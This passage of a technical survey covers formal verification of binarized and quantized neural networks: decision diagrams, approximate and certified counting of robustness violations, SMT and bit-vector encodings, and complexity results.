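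The basic limit is the size of the diagrams. In BNNQuanalyst's variable order, a block's inputs come before its outputs, so a path has fixed the whole output vector by the time it reaches the first output variable. The diagram therefore has at least one node for every output vector the region can produce. Wider layers and larger radii increase that number. So far, only small radii have been feasible for layers of 100 neurons, and binarized networks in practical use can have layers many times as wide.

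The size of a block's diagram depends on the variable order, so a different order might make it smaller. A single neuron's diagram has the same size in every order because its constraint is symmetric in its literals. Zhang and colleagues read the pixels row by row and used the same order throughout. It is unclear how much a better order would reduce the size. Pairing inputs with outputs works well for the copying function, but it isn't possible in a fully connected layer, where every output depends on every input.

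The inputs also have to be single bits. Zhang and colleagues shrank most of the images in their experiments, to 10 by 10 pixels for P6 to P9, and turned every pixel black or white. At distance 4, an attacker may therefore flip four pixels from one color to the other, whereas most work on robustness considers small changes to every gray level. An 8-bit pixel would take eight variables, and its bits would contribute 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 to the weighted sum. The first layer would then no longer count literals, so the grid would not describe it. Zhang and colleagues list multi-bit networks as future work.

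A decision diagram is usually unnecessary for checking only whether a counterexample exists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BDD4BNN may be slower than SAT-based tools for this task. A SAT solver can stop at the first counterexample it finds, while BDD4BNN has to build a diagram representing every input in the region before it can answer.

### What a finished diagram can answer

Once the diagrams exist, counting misclassified inputs takes a single pass, and the next section compares the results with those of approximate counters. Checking whether an attacker can reach a particular wrong class is even easier, because the class is unreachable exactly when its diagram is the false leaf. For example, P9 classifies no input within distance 2 of the test image of a 9 as a 0, 1 or 2. This check is useful when some mistakes are worse than others.

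BNNQuanalyst can also search for the largest safe Hamming distance, where a distance is safe if the share of misclassified inputs within it is at or below a chosen threshold. The search starts at some distance $r$ and moves in one direction. If the share is too high, the tool lowers $r$ step by step and intersects the existing diagrams with the smaller region, without processing the network again. If the share is acceptable, it raises $r$ by 1, builds diagrams only for the inputs at exactly the new distance, and merges them with the old ones. With a threshold of zero, the result is the maximum robustness radius. The search may miss a larger safe distance if the threshold is above zero, because the share can fall again as the distance grows.

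Zhang and colleagues ran this search on P7, P8, P9 and P12 with ten images each, at thresholds of 0 and 3 percent. It finished in 73 of the 80 cases. At a threshold of zero, the safe distance was 0 in 18 of the 30 cases for the three smaller networks, meaning that flipping a single pixel could change the answer. For P12, the safe distance ranged from 1 to at least 6. Most P12 searches took between 39 seconds and about 10 minutes, but one timed out after the tool had established distance 6.

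Two further queries help to explain a decision. The first looks for a minimal set of features that suffices for it. If these features keep their values, the network chooses the same class however the others change within the region, and removing any feature from the set would break this guarantee. Logicians call such a set a prime implicant. A class can have several of them. In the small network above, $x_1=-1$ alone suffices for class B, and so does $x_3=-1$.

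The second query finds features that every input of a class shares. In the region of the small network, both inputs of class B have $x_2=+1$. This value is necessary for class B there but not sufficient, since (+1, +1, +1) also has it and belongs to class A. It is not necessary outside the region, where (−1, −1, −1) belongs to class B.

Zhang and colleagues applied both queries to P12. They first let the 28 pixels in the top row of an image of a 0 take any values. The smallest sufficient set was empty, so P12 classifies all $2^{28}$ versions of the image, about 268 million, as a 0. They then took the inputs within distance 4 of an image of an 8, selected those that P12 mistakes for a 4, and computed the pixels on which all of the selected inputs agree. Shih had used sufficient sets in the same way for the network that separates 0s from 8s, with a guarantee for every image that keeps the chosen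 pixels and is within distance 6 of the original.

These explanations are exact, unlike those from most methods for explaining neural networks, which approximate the network near an input. However, they are guaranteed only within the region of inputs that the diagram covers. A set of pixels that suffices when an attacker may flip up to four others may no longer suffice when the attacker may flip five.

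## Counting how many inputs violate a property

BNNQuanalyst counts misclassified inputs exactly, in one pass over its finished diagrams, but the diagrams grow too large for wide layers and large input regions. Counters based on SAT solvers don't use diagrams and can handle far larger sets of inputs, though they give only approximate counts.

### Why count violations

A yes-or-no check of a binarized network usually finds a counterexample, as in 835 of the 960 robustness queries in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. A proof that no counterexample exists settles the question, as *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, but a single counterexample shows little about how vulnerable a network is. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives the example of two compressed networks that deviate too far from the original, one on 0.5 percent of inputs and the other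 on 10 percent, where a yes-or-no check rejects both and cannot rank them.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, call the share of inputs that violate a property the violation rate. For an input condition $\varphi$, a network $N$ and an output condition $\psi$, it is

$$\mathrm{VR} = \frac{|\{x : \varphi(x) \text{ and not } \psi(N(x))\}|}{|\{x : \varphi(x)\}|}$$

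In QVIP's 63-input region, the rate is 56 percent. Marzari and colleagues suggest using the rate to choose between networks that both fail a check and to guide training towards fewer violations. They also interpret it as the probability of a violation, which is correct if every input in the region is equally likely.

Most regions are too large to check input by input. An image with 784 one-bit pixels has about $1.57\times10^{10}$ neighbours within Hamming distance 4, so a program that runs the network a million times per second would need more than four hours to check them all. Fixing 4 pixels of a 100-pixel image and leaving the others free gives $2^{96}$ inputs, which would take the same program about $2.5\times10^{15}$ years.

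*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proves that counting violations for binarized networks is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary Boolean formula. One binarized neuron can compute whether a clause holds, and a final neuron with threshold $n$ can check that all $n$ clauses do, so the network accepts exactly the formula's solutions. Such counting problems are #P-hard, and computer scientists believe they are much harder than finding a single solution.

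Random sampling works well when violations are common. About 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate the violation rate to within one percentage point with 99 percent confidence, whatever the size of the region. But if the true rate is one in ten million, a sample of that size will almost certainly contain no violations, which is the same result a perfectly robust network would give. Baluta and colleagues therefore wanted a bound on the relative error, which is also informative when violations are rare.

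### Approximate counting by hashing

The method starts from a formula whose solutions are the violating inputs and adds random XOR constraints. For each constraint, the counter picks a random subset of the variables and requires the number of true ones to be even or odd, with equal probability. Each solution satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2, so each constraint removes about half of the solutions. After $m$ constraints, the remaining solutions form one of $2^m$ cells. The counter uses a SAT solver to list the $n$ solutions in that cell and estimates the total as $n\cdot 2^m$.

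The five-input neuron from the previous sections outputs +1 when at least three of its literals $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_5$ are true, which gives 16 solutions. In this example, the first constraint covers $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and the second covers $\ell_3$, $\ell_4$ and $\ell_5$. The table shows how many solutions each cell contains.

| | Even number of $\ell_3,\ell_4,\ell_5$ true | Odd number true |
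|---|---|---|
| Even number of $\ell_1,\ell_2$ true | 3 | 5 |
| Odd number true | 6 | 2 |

The counter looks at only one cell and multiplies its size by 4, so its estimate is 12, 20, 24 or 8. These average to 16, the correct number, but a single estimate can be off by a factor of 2.

Practical counters reduce the error by using cells with dozens of solutions. If the true count is $C$, the expected number of solutions in a cell is $\mu = C/2^m$. Any two solutions land in the cell independently of each other, so the variance of the cell's size is at most $\mu$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the size differs from $\mu$ by more than $t\mu$ is at most $1/(t^2\mu)$. For $\mu = 50$ and $t = 0.44$, this is about 10 percent. The counter repeats the procedure with new constraints and takes the median, which makes a large error much less likely.

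The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an error probability $\delta$, and the reported count $c$ satisfies

$$\Pr\left[\frac{C}{1+\varepsilon} \le c \le (1+\varepsilon)\,C\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

ApproxMC, the counter that Baluta and colleagues used, gives this guarantee no matter how small $C$ is. If there are only a few solutions, it lists them all without adding XOR constraints, so the count is exact.

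The auxiliary variables in a clause encoding can distort the count. Baluta and colleagues give an example that encodes the condition that $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both true. The encoding leaves one auxiliary variable free, so the formula has two solutions even though only one input meets the condition. The counter must count distinct assignments to the input variables alone. Baluta and colleagues proved that counting this way gives the correct number for their encoding of a whole network.

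### NPAQ and its applications

Baluta and colleagues built the method into a tool called NPAQ and ran it with $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$. They trained 84 binarized networks with one to three hidden layers and between 4,692 and 53,010 parameters, and derived 1,056 formulas from them. NPAQ had 24 hours and one processor core for each formula. It solved 1,025 of them, most within 12 hours. The size of the network affected the solving time, but the number of violations had little effect. Of the 31 timeouts, 27 came from the largest architecture, with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons.

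The first application was robustness on MNIST images shrunk to 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels. The table gives the average share of misclassified neighbours for 30 images. If NPAQ did not finish all 30, the number in brackets shows how many it finished.

| Hidden layers | Accuracy | Up to 2 pixels flipped | 3 flipped | 4 flipped | 5 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
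| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% (26) |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% (29) | 21.2% (26) | 38.7% (13) |

Hashing was not essential for these queries. Even with 5 flipped pixels, there are only about 75 million inputs, so all of them could be run. If the rate is 11 percent, 100 random samples would estimate it to within a factor of 1.8 more than 90 percent of the time.

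Baluta and colleagues also tested an earlier suggestion that adversarial training can make binarized networks less robust. They compared 16 adversarially trained networks with networks trained without it and found more misclassified neighbours in 11 of the 16. NPAQ's guarantee is too weak to support this comparison. If each count may be off by a factor of 1.8, two counts must differ by a factor of $1.8^2 = 3.24$ before their order is certain, and the averages differed by less than a factor of 1.9. Each region contained only 5,051 inputs, so the misclassified ones could easily have been counted exactly.

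The other two applications involve far too many inputs to check one by one. In a trojan attack, the attacker trains a network to output a chosen class whenever the input contains a small pattern, the trigger. Attackers usually measure success on test images with the trigger added. NPAQ instead counted successes among all $2^{96}$ inputs that contain the trigger, and the results were very different. One network gave the chosen class for 77.7 percent of the test images but only 0.19 percent of all inputs with the trigger. Almost all of these inputs look like random noise, though, so the low count doesn't matter to an attacker who cares about real images.

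For the fairness application, Baluta and colleagues trained networks to predict from 66 bits of census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. NPAQ estimated how often the prediction changes when only the recorded gender changes. In the network with one hidden layer, switching from female to male raised the predicted income for 9.1 percent of the possible inputs and lowered it for 2.1 percent. In the largest network, the switch raised it for 5.8 percent and lowered it for 10.2 percent.

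The fairness results also give a rough check on NPAQ's accuracy. The prediction can rise, fall or stay the same, so the three shares should add up to 100 percent. NPAQ estimated each share separately, and the totals ranged from 98 to 103 percent across 12 combinations of network and personal feature. The actual errors therefore seem much smaller than the guarantee allows.

A tighter guarantee takes much more time. The Chebyshev bound requires the cell size to grow in proportion to $(1+1/\varepsilon)^2$, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ needs cells about 24 times as large as $\varepsilon = 0.8$. For one fairness query, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.8 to 0.1 increased the solving time from 20 minutes to almost 9 hours. When Baluta and colleagues also reduced $\delta$ to 0.01, the query exceeded the 24-hour limit. On the three queries they tested, the different settings changed the count by at most about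 10 percent.

### Exact and approximate counts compared

Exact counts make it possible to measure NPAQ's errors directly. Zhang and colleagues ran NPAQ and BNNQuanalyst on 360 robustness queries, covering four MNIST networks, 30 images and Hamming distances 2, 3 and 4. With a limit of eight hours per query, NPAQ solved 294 and BNNQuanalyst solved all of them. The table shows results for three of the networks, using BNNQuanalyst's sequential version and averaging only over the queries that NPAQ solved.

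| Network | Hidden layers | Distance | Solved by NPAQ | NPAQ time | BNNQuanalyst time | NPAQ's average count too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P7 | 100 | 2 | 30 of 30 | 317 s | 0.8 s | 0.6% |
| | | 3 | 30 of 30 | 1,143 s | 22 s | 4.4% |
| | | 4 | 30 of 30 | 4,090 s | 707 s | 1.9% |
| P9 | 100, 50 | 2 | 30 of 30 | 478 s | 2.0 s | 2.2% |
| | | 3 | 30 of 30 | 2,762 s | 57 s | 5.4% |
| | | 4 | 28 of 30 | 5,197 s | 1,285 s | 3.3% |
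| P12 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 2 | 16 of 30 | 14,355 s | 8.9 s | 7.4% |
| | | 3 | 7 of 30 | 20,029 s | 11 s | no violations |
| | | 4 | 3 of 30 | 22,538 s | 10 s | no violations |

BNNQuanalyst was faster in every row, but its lead shrank as the region grew. On P7, each additional flipped pixel multiplied its time by about 30 and NPAQ's by less than 4. If both trends continued, NPAQ would catch up with the sequential version at about distance 5. The parallel version has a larger lead, and with 39 workers it was still 106 times faster than NPAQ on P7 at distance 4. BNNQuanalyst's diagrams were much better for P12, which has four narrow layers, because NPAQ timed out on 64 of the 90 queries.

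Hashing works better for questions about nearly the whole input space. BNNQuanalyst could not cover all $2^{64}$ inputs of the small network P5, whereas NPAQ estimated counts over $2^{96}$ inputs for networks with hundreds of neurons.

NPAQ's counts were also much more accurate than its guarantee requires. At $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the guarantee allows an estimate to be up to 44 percent too low or 80 percent too high, and one in five may be even further off. All 294 estimates were within 20 percent of the exact count. This is good evidence that NPAQ will be about as accurate on similar queries, but only the looser bound is proved.

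### Certified counts

Relying on an approximate count means trusting both the proof of its guarantee and the program that computed it. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) addresses both with a machine-checked proof of ApproxMC's guarantee and a program that checks individual runs. Yang and colleagues extended this work to binarized networks, using the same native neuron constraints as their solver for yes-or-no questions.

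For each run, the counter produces a certificate that records how many XOR constraints it used and which solutions it found in each cell. The checker confirms that every listed solution is correct. To confirm that a cell contains no others, it adds constraints that exclude the listed solutions and checks a proof that the resulting formula is unsatisfiable.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on the 960 robustness queries with $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per query. It produced fully certified counts for 827 queries, compared with 41 for the earlier clause-based system. The clause-based counter solved 663 queries, but its certificates had to record the value of every auxiliary variable in every solution, and most were too large to check in time. On the queries that both systems certified, the new one was 218 times faster on average.

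Native constraints also help when no certificate is required. In that setting, the new counter solved 868 queries, while ApproxMC solved 770 using clauses and the exact counter Ganak solved 424.

Under these loose settings, if the true number of violations is 1,000, a certified count may be anywhere from 556 to 1,800, with up to a 20 percent chance of falling outside even this range. Across 827 counts, the guarantee alone would allow about 165 such failures on average. A certified count is therefore suitable for distinguishing a violation rate of 0.1 percent from one of 10 percent, but not 4 percent from 5 percent.

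The certificate also cannot show that the XOR constraints were chosen at random. In the five-input example, someone who wanted a low count could choose the cell with 2 solutions and report 8 instead of 16, and the list of solutions in that cell would still be correct and complete. If whoever runs the counter has an interest in the result, the random bits must come from a source they do not control.

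### Counting with more than one bit per number

Multi-bit networks need a different encoding because their neurons add weighted integers instead of counting literals. Downing, Eiers and colleagues (2024) presented VerQ2 in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*. To their knowledge, it was the first tool to count violations in such networks. They tested it on networks that use 8-bit numbers with 4 fractional bits.

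VerQ2 uses symbolic execution, which means that it runs the network on variables instead of specific numbers and records the conditions under which each step happens. At every neuron there are three cases: the rounded sum is at or below the lower limit, at or above the upper limit, or in between. VerQ2 follows each case that some input in the region can reach and uses the SMT solver Z3 to rule out the others. In the middle case, it introduces a whole-number variable $v$ for the neuron's value. If $s$ is the integer sum before rounding and $d$ is the number of fractional bits, $v$ is the rounded value exactly when

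$$2^d v - 2^{d-1} \;\le\; s \;<\; 2^d v + 2^{d-1}$$

For $d = 4$ and $s = 137$, the only solution is $v = 9$, since $136 \le 137 < 152$. The rounding is thus exact, with ties rounded up, and every condition is a linear inequality over whole numbers.

With $n$ neurons there can be up to $3^n$ combinations of cases, although a small region rules out most of them. At the end of each remaining path, VerQ2 counts the misclassified inputs that follow it. Two specialized counters failed to solve even simple examples within an hour. VerQ2 therefore uses Z3 to find one misclassified input, excludes it and repeats until none is left. Unlike hashing, this approach slows down as the number of violations grows.

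Downing and colleagues compared two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 voice measurements. They varied two of one patient's measurements over 33 values each, giving a region of 1,089 inputs. The first network misclassified 12 of these inputs and the second misclassified 273. A yes-or-no verifier would have reported only that neither network was robust. But a count for one region does not determine which network is better overall. Over 11 such regions, the second network had the lower average violation rate, 4.6 percent compared with 9.6 percent.

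In their main experiment, Downing and colleagues let 11 of the 22 measurements vary by up to 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. They tested 16 networks with 15 to 70 hidden neurons, on ten regions each, with a limit of 30 minutes per region. VerQ2 gave an exact count in 119 of the 160 tests. The count was zero in 114 of these, where a yes-or-no verifier would have been equally informative, and above zero in only five. In the other 41 tests, VerQ2 found some violations but could not determine the total.

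The exact answers took about a minute on average, while Downing and colleagues estimate that running the network on every input would have taken more than 22 hours per region. The three regions whose sizes they list contain 3 to 4 billion inputs. At that size, their estimate implies roughly 40,000 inputs per second, which is slow for networks this small. A well-optimized program for running every input would therefore reduce VerQ2's advantage considerably.

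They also compared VerQ2 with their own version of Provero, a tool that estimates robustness by sampling. For the tests that VerQ2 solved exactly, Provero narrowed the violation rate only to a range about 0.2 percentage points wide. For the 41 unfinished tests, Provero's bound was tighter than VerQ2's by 5.6 percentage points on average, so sampling worked better for the regions with many violations, though its bounds hold only with high probability.

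### From a count to a failure rate

A violation rate gives equal weight to every input in the region, but some inputs are much more likely than others in practice. Of the inputs within Hamming distance 4 of a 784-pixel image, 99.5 percent differ from it in exactly 4 pixels, so the rate depends almost entirely on these. If a faulty camera flipped each pixel independently with a probability of 0.1 percent, exactly 4 pixels would flip in only about 0.7 percent of images, and most images would have at most one flipped pixel. The network's failure rate with this camera could be very different from its violation rate.

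Decision diagrams can take such probabilities into account. If the pixels flip independently, the pass that counts solutions can add up the solutions' probabilities instead. Baluta and colleagues note that hashing-based counters can also be extended to weighted inputs, but leave this to future work.

A low violation rate offers little protection against an attacker, who searches for violations instead of waiting for one to occur by chance. In one region of 2.95 billion inputs, VerQ2 found exactly 374 violations, or about one in every 7.9 million inputs. But VerQ2 counts violations by finding each one. An attacker who knows the weights could use the same method and stop at the first, so only a count of zero guarantees safety against such an attacker.

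Counting is easier to justify when failures are accidental. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020), a survey, notes that a few counterexamples seem acceptable in a neural network but not in a conventional program. Tolerating a few can also let a proof cover a larger region. For P12 and a test image of a 9, BNNQuanalyst found a safe Hamming distance of 3 if no input may be misclassified, and 6 if up to 3 percent of inputs may be misclassified.

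Certification is another reason to count violating inputs, since the vehicle safety standards that Zhang and colleagues cite specify failure rates. Those rates are for failures in operation, so to derive one from a count around one test image, a manufacturer would also have to know how likely each perturbation is and how often similar images occur on the road.

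## Bit-vector solving for multi-bit networks, and how hard the problem is

One-bit weights reduce a neuron to a count, which makes the SAT encodings and decision diagrams for binarized networks possible. A neuron with 6-bit or 8-bit weights multiplies and adds integers, so a solver also has to handle carries and shifts. Bit-vector logic includes these operations, and the first complete verifier for multi-bit networks used it.

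### From a layer to a formula

Giacobbe and colleagues describe each neuron with three equations. For integer inputs $x_j$, integer weights $w_j$, a bias $b$, $F$ fractional bits and an upper limit $M$, they are

$$s=\sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad t = b + (s \gg F), \qquad y = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t<0\\ M & \text{if } t\ge M\\ t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The symbol $\gg$ denotes a right shift, which drops the lowest $F$ bits. The weights are constants, and everything else is an unknown bit string of fixed length. The full formula is the conjunction of all the neuron equations, the input condition and the negated property, so any values that satisfy it contain a counterexample.

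In QVIP's example, the first hidden neuron's sum for the input (10, 2) is 50, or 110010 in binary. Dropping the last four bits leaves binary 11, or 3, which the clamp doesn't change.

Boolector, the solver that worked best for Giacobbe and colleagues, first runs a fast local search, which can find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists. If it finds none, Boolector turns to bit-blasting, which replaces every bit string with separate Boolean variables and every operation with a logic circuit. To add two numbers, the circuit works from the lowest bit upward. Each bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of the two input bits and the incoming carry are 1, and the outgoing carry is 1 if at least two of them are. Multiplying by a constant takes a few shifted additions, such as $9x = x + 8x$. Shifting by a fixed distance needs no circuit because it only renames the bits. The clamp becomes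 two comparisons and a choice for each output bit. An ordinary SAT solver then looks for an assignment that satisfies the resulting clauses.

These formulas are large. Adding one bit position takes 14 clauses in the standard translation. Adding up the products for a neuron with 784 inputs and 26-bit sums therefore takes about 285,000 clauses, and a layer of 64 such neurons takes about 18 million before any simplification.

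### Reordering the sums

A processor adds the products one at a time to a running total. A formula that follows this order contains a chain of 783 additions for each first-layer neuron, and the first product passes through all of them. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum in half, split each half again, and so on, so that no product passes through more than ten additions. The number of additions stays the same, and the total does not change because integer addition is exact.

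They tested both orders on the same MNIST network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, that they used to show that robustness can rise and fall as the number of bits changes. They ran 14 robustness queries at a time on a 14-core machine, with a limit of 16 hours per query. The table gives Boolector's median times.

| Bits | One product at a time | Balanced sum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 h 25 min | 18 min |
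| 7 | over 16 h | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | over 16 h | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | over 16 h | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | over 16 h | 8 h 58 min |

Going from 6 to 7 bits made the balanced formula take about five times as long to solve, and each further bit multiplied the time by 1.5 to 2.5. The other solvers, Z3, CVC4 and Yices, ran out of time or memory even on the 6-bit network, whichever order the formula used. Giacobbe and colleagues count 890 neurons in the network, but 784 of these are inputs, which leaves 106 computed neurons and about 52,500 weights for the solver to handle.

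They also tried a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons and 98.56 percent accuracy. At 6 bits, they proved 99 percent of the tested images robust, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every query timed out.

Bit-vector formulas can also express properties other than robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues measured the largest gender gap in predicted mathematics scores by putting two copies of the same network into one formula. The copies received inputs that differed only in gender, and the formula required their outputs to differ by more than a bound $\beta$. The researchers raised $\beta$ until the formula had no solution, which gave the exact maximum gap.

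### A fixed-point theory and a route through C code

With plain bit-vectors, whoever writes the encoding must get every shift and width right. In *An SMT theory of fixed-point arithmetic*, Baranowski, He and colleagues (2020) defined a theory of fixed-point numbers, with a syntax for the operations and an exact definition of what each one computes. They gave two ways to solve formulas in this theory, one by translating them into bit-vectors and the other by translating them into real arithmetic. Their case study was verifying quantized networks. The networks were small, which Henzinger and colleagues attribute to the solvers being prototypes meant for reference.

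Sena, Xidan Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, start with a C program that computes the network. They replace each arithmetic operation with a function that returns the fixed-point result for a chosen number of integer and fractional bits. The user adds an "assume" statement that restricts the inputs and an "assert" statement that the outputs must satisfy. The program analyser FRAMA-C then computes an interval for every variable and inserts it as a further assumption. The software verifier ESBMC turns the resulting program into a formula for an SMT solver.

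One of their examples shows why the functions must match the device. A network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-3x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+4x_2)$, and its output must be at least 2.7. At the input (0.749, 0.498), the real-valued output is 2.745. If the device truncates the inputs to six fractional bits, they become 47/64 and 31/64, and the output is 172/64, or about 2.69, which violates the property. If it rounds them to the nearest multiple of 1/64 instead, the output is 2.75 and the property holds.

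Working on code also allows activation functions other than ReLU. Bit-vector logic has no exponential function, so Sena and colleagues replace curves such as the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, with a lookup table. On an interval of length $L$ where the slope is at most $\lambda$, a table with

$$N \ge 1 + \frac{L\lambda}{\varepsilon}$$

evenly spaced entries is off by at most $\varepsilon$. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so between −20 and 20 an error of at most 0.01 takes 1,001 entries.

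Their detailed experiments used two small networks in 8, 16 and 32 bits. One classifies iris flowers and has 4 inputs, 7 hidden neurons and 3 outputs. The other recognizes vowels in 5-by-5-pixel images and has two hidden layers, with 10 and 4 neurons, and 5 outputs. They also report verifying networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour.

A finer table makes the formula harder to solve. With inputs rounded to two decimal places, all 81 queries about the iris network and all 75 about the vowel network finished. With three decimal places, 11 of the iris queries and 55 of the vowel queries ran out of memory, including every query for which the coarser table had produced a counterexample. Going from one to two decimal places changed one verdict on the vowel network from "violated" to "safe". Sena and colleagues ran the two-decimal counterexamples on a version of the network with the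 true activation function, and all of them were valid. A "safe" verdict cannot be tested that way, and it is exact only for a device that uses the same table.

Yices was the fastest solver in these experiments, sometimes 100 times faster than Boolector, although it had failed on the 6-bit MNIST network. ESBMC's formulas also contain arrays, which may explain the difference. No query finished within 128 GB of memory unless redundant expressions were removed before solving. FRAMA-C's intervals cut the time by a factor of up to 100 for properties that hold but had no visible effect for properties that fail.

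### Simplifying the formula in advance

Henzinger and colleagues used intervals more systematically. They ran interval analysis on the quantized network before building the formula, then simplified the formula in three ways.

The bounds often determine what the clamp does. If a neuron's sum is never positive, its output is 0. If the sum always reaches the upper limit, the output is that limit. If the sum always stays between the two, the clamp is unnecessary, and removing it saves the solver a case distinction. In QVIP's example with the first input between 8 and 12 and the second between 0 and 2, one hidden neuron stays between 2 and 7 and the other between 12 and 20, so neither needs a clamp. The printed rule for removing the clamp has its bounds swapped and, applied literally, would also remove the clamp for a neuron that ranges from −5 to 5.

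The bounds also show how many bits a sum needs. Without them, the formula must leave room for the largest conceivable sum, which takes 23 bits for 784 inputs and 6-bit numbers. If interval analysis shows that the sum lies between $l$ and $u$, then

$$1+\log_2\left(\max\{|l|,|u|\}+1\right)$$

bits are enough. A sum between −300 and 900 needs only 11.

The remaining technique reuses multiplications. Low-bit weights are often equal or differ by a factor of a power of two. If the formula already contains $3x$, for example, shifting it one place to the left gives $6x$. Henzinger and colleagues sort the weights on a neuron's outgoing connections by size and check whether each product equals an earlier one, its negative, or a shifted copy of it. With 6-bit weights, a neuron then needs at most 32 multiplications, however many outgoing connections it has.

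They tested the simplified encoding on 6-bit networks with the same layer sizes as before, this time using quantization-aware training. The table shows how many robustness queries Boolector solved with this encoding and with Giacobbe and colleagues' encoding, using CaDiCaL as the SAT solver in both cases.

| Radius | MNIST, earlier encoding | MNIST, simplified | Fashion MNIST, earlier encoding | Fashion MNIST, simplified |
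|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 of 99 | 99 of 99 | 44 of 87 | 76 of 87 |
| 2 | 20 of 99 | 94 of 99 | 7 of 90 | 73 of 90 |
| 3 | 2 of 96 | 71 of 96 | 1 of 43 | 27 of 43 |
| 4 | 1 of 97 | 54 of 97 | 0 of 44 | 18 of 44 |

The median time for a solved MNIST query fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, a factor of 560. (The paper gives no unit for these times, but its total running time shows that they are in seconds.) The mean fell by a factor of only 44, partly because the simplified encoding also let the solver finish many harder queries, which took longer. Henzinger and colleagues report a speed-up of over three orders of magnitude, but that also includes the switch from an older SAT solver, Lingeling, to CaDiCaL.

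Switching off one technique at a time shows where the gain comes from.

| Switched off | MNIST queries solved, of 391 | Total time for solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 318 | 7.9 h |
| reuse of multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h |
| minimal bit-widths | 315 | 5.1 h |
| simplification of the clamp | 88 | 83.2 h |
| interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 h |

Almost all of the improvement comes from simplifying the clamp. Without that change, minimal bit widths and reused multiplications did slightly worse than the earlier encoding, which has none of these simplifications and solved 115 of these queries with the same SAT solver. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that these two techniques create dependencies between variables that hinder Boolector's local search.

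This dependence on intervals also limits the method, because the intervals widen as the radius grows and fewer clamps can be removed. That fits the decline from 99 solved queries at radius 1 to 54 at radius 4. Henzinger and colleagues concluded that giving a solver one large, finished formula has limits, and that encoding and solving should be more closely integrated. QVIP later outperformed this approach using integer linear programming.

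### Complexity with linear conditions

Verifiers for real-valued networks could handle much larger networks by then. Henzinger and colleagues asked whether verifiers for quantized networks lagged because the tools were immature or because the problem was harder.

Computational complexity describes how the effort needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its description. The problem here is to decide whether some input satisfies one condition and produces an output that satisfies another. If the output condition is the negated property, such an input is a counterexample. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

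The problem is NP-complete for real-valued ReLU networks with linear inequalities as conditions. According to Alsmann and colleagues, several papers had claimed this before Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved it in 2021. The problem is in NP because a list of which ReLUs are active serves as evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. Once the list is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can determine whether a suitable input exists.

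To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, the proof translates 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses of three literals, into a network with one input per variable. An input of 1 means true and 0 means false, and $1-x$ computes the negation of $x$. If $s$ is the sum of a clause's three literals, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$$

is 1 when at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. For $n$ clauses with outputs $c_1,\dots,c_n$, a final neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(c_1+\dots+c_n-(n-1))$, which is 1 only if all clauses are true. Extra neurons detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, and the output condition rules these out. The network can therefore reach the required output exactly when the formula has a solution.

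Alsmann and colleagues show that membership in NP is even simpler to prove for a quantized network, because the input itself is the evidence and checking it means running the network once. An image with 784 8-bit pixels gives 6,272 bits of evidence. The translation from 3-SAT still works, since it needs only the constants 0, 1 and 1/2 and enough integer bits to count the clauses. If the network combines the clauses in pairs instead of all at once, no value exceeds 3, so 8 bits are enough for formulas of any length.

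### Neurons with exponentially many bits

Henzinger and colleagues proved a stronger hardness result for a different kind of output condition, one that applies "and", "or" and "not" to whole bit strings at once and compares the results. Such a condition can state, for example, that an output is even, which linear inequalities over a range of integers cannot express without extra variables. With these conditions, the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

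The proof translates quantified Boolean formulas into networks. One such formula is "for every $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that for every $x_3$, $x_2$ equals $x_1$". Its two "for every" variables can take four combinations of values, so each neuron gets four bits, one per combination.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
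| $x_2$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ | $b$ |

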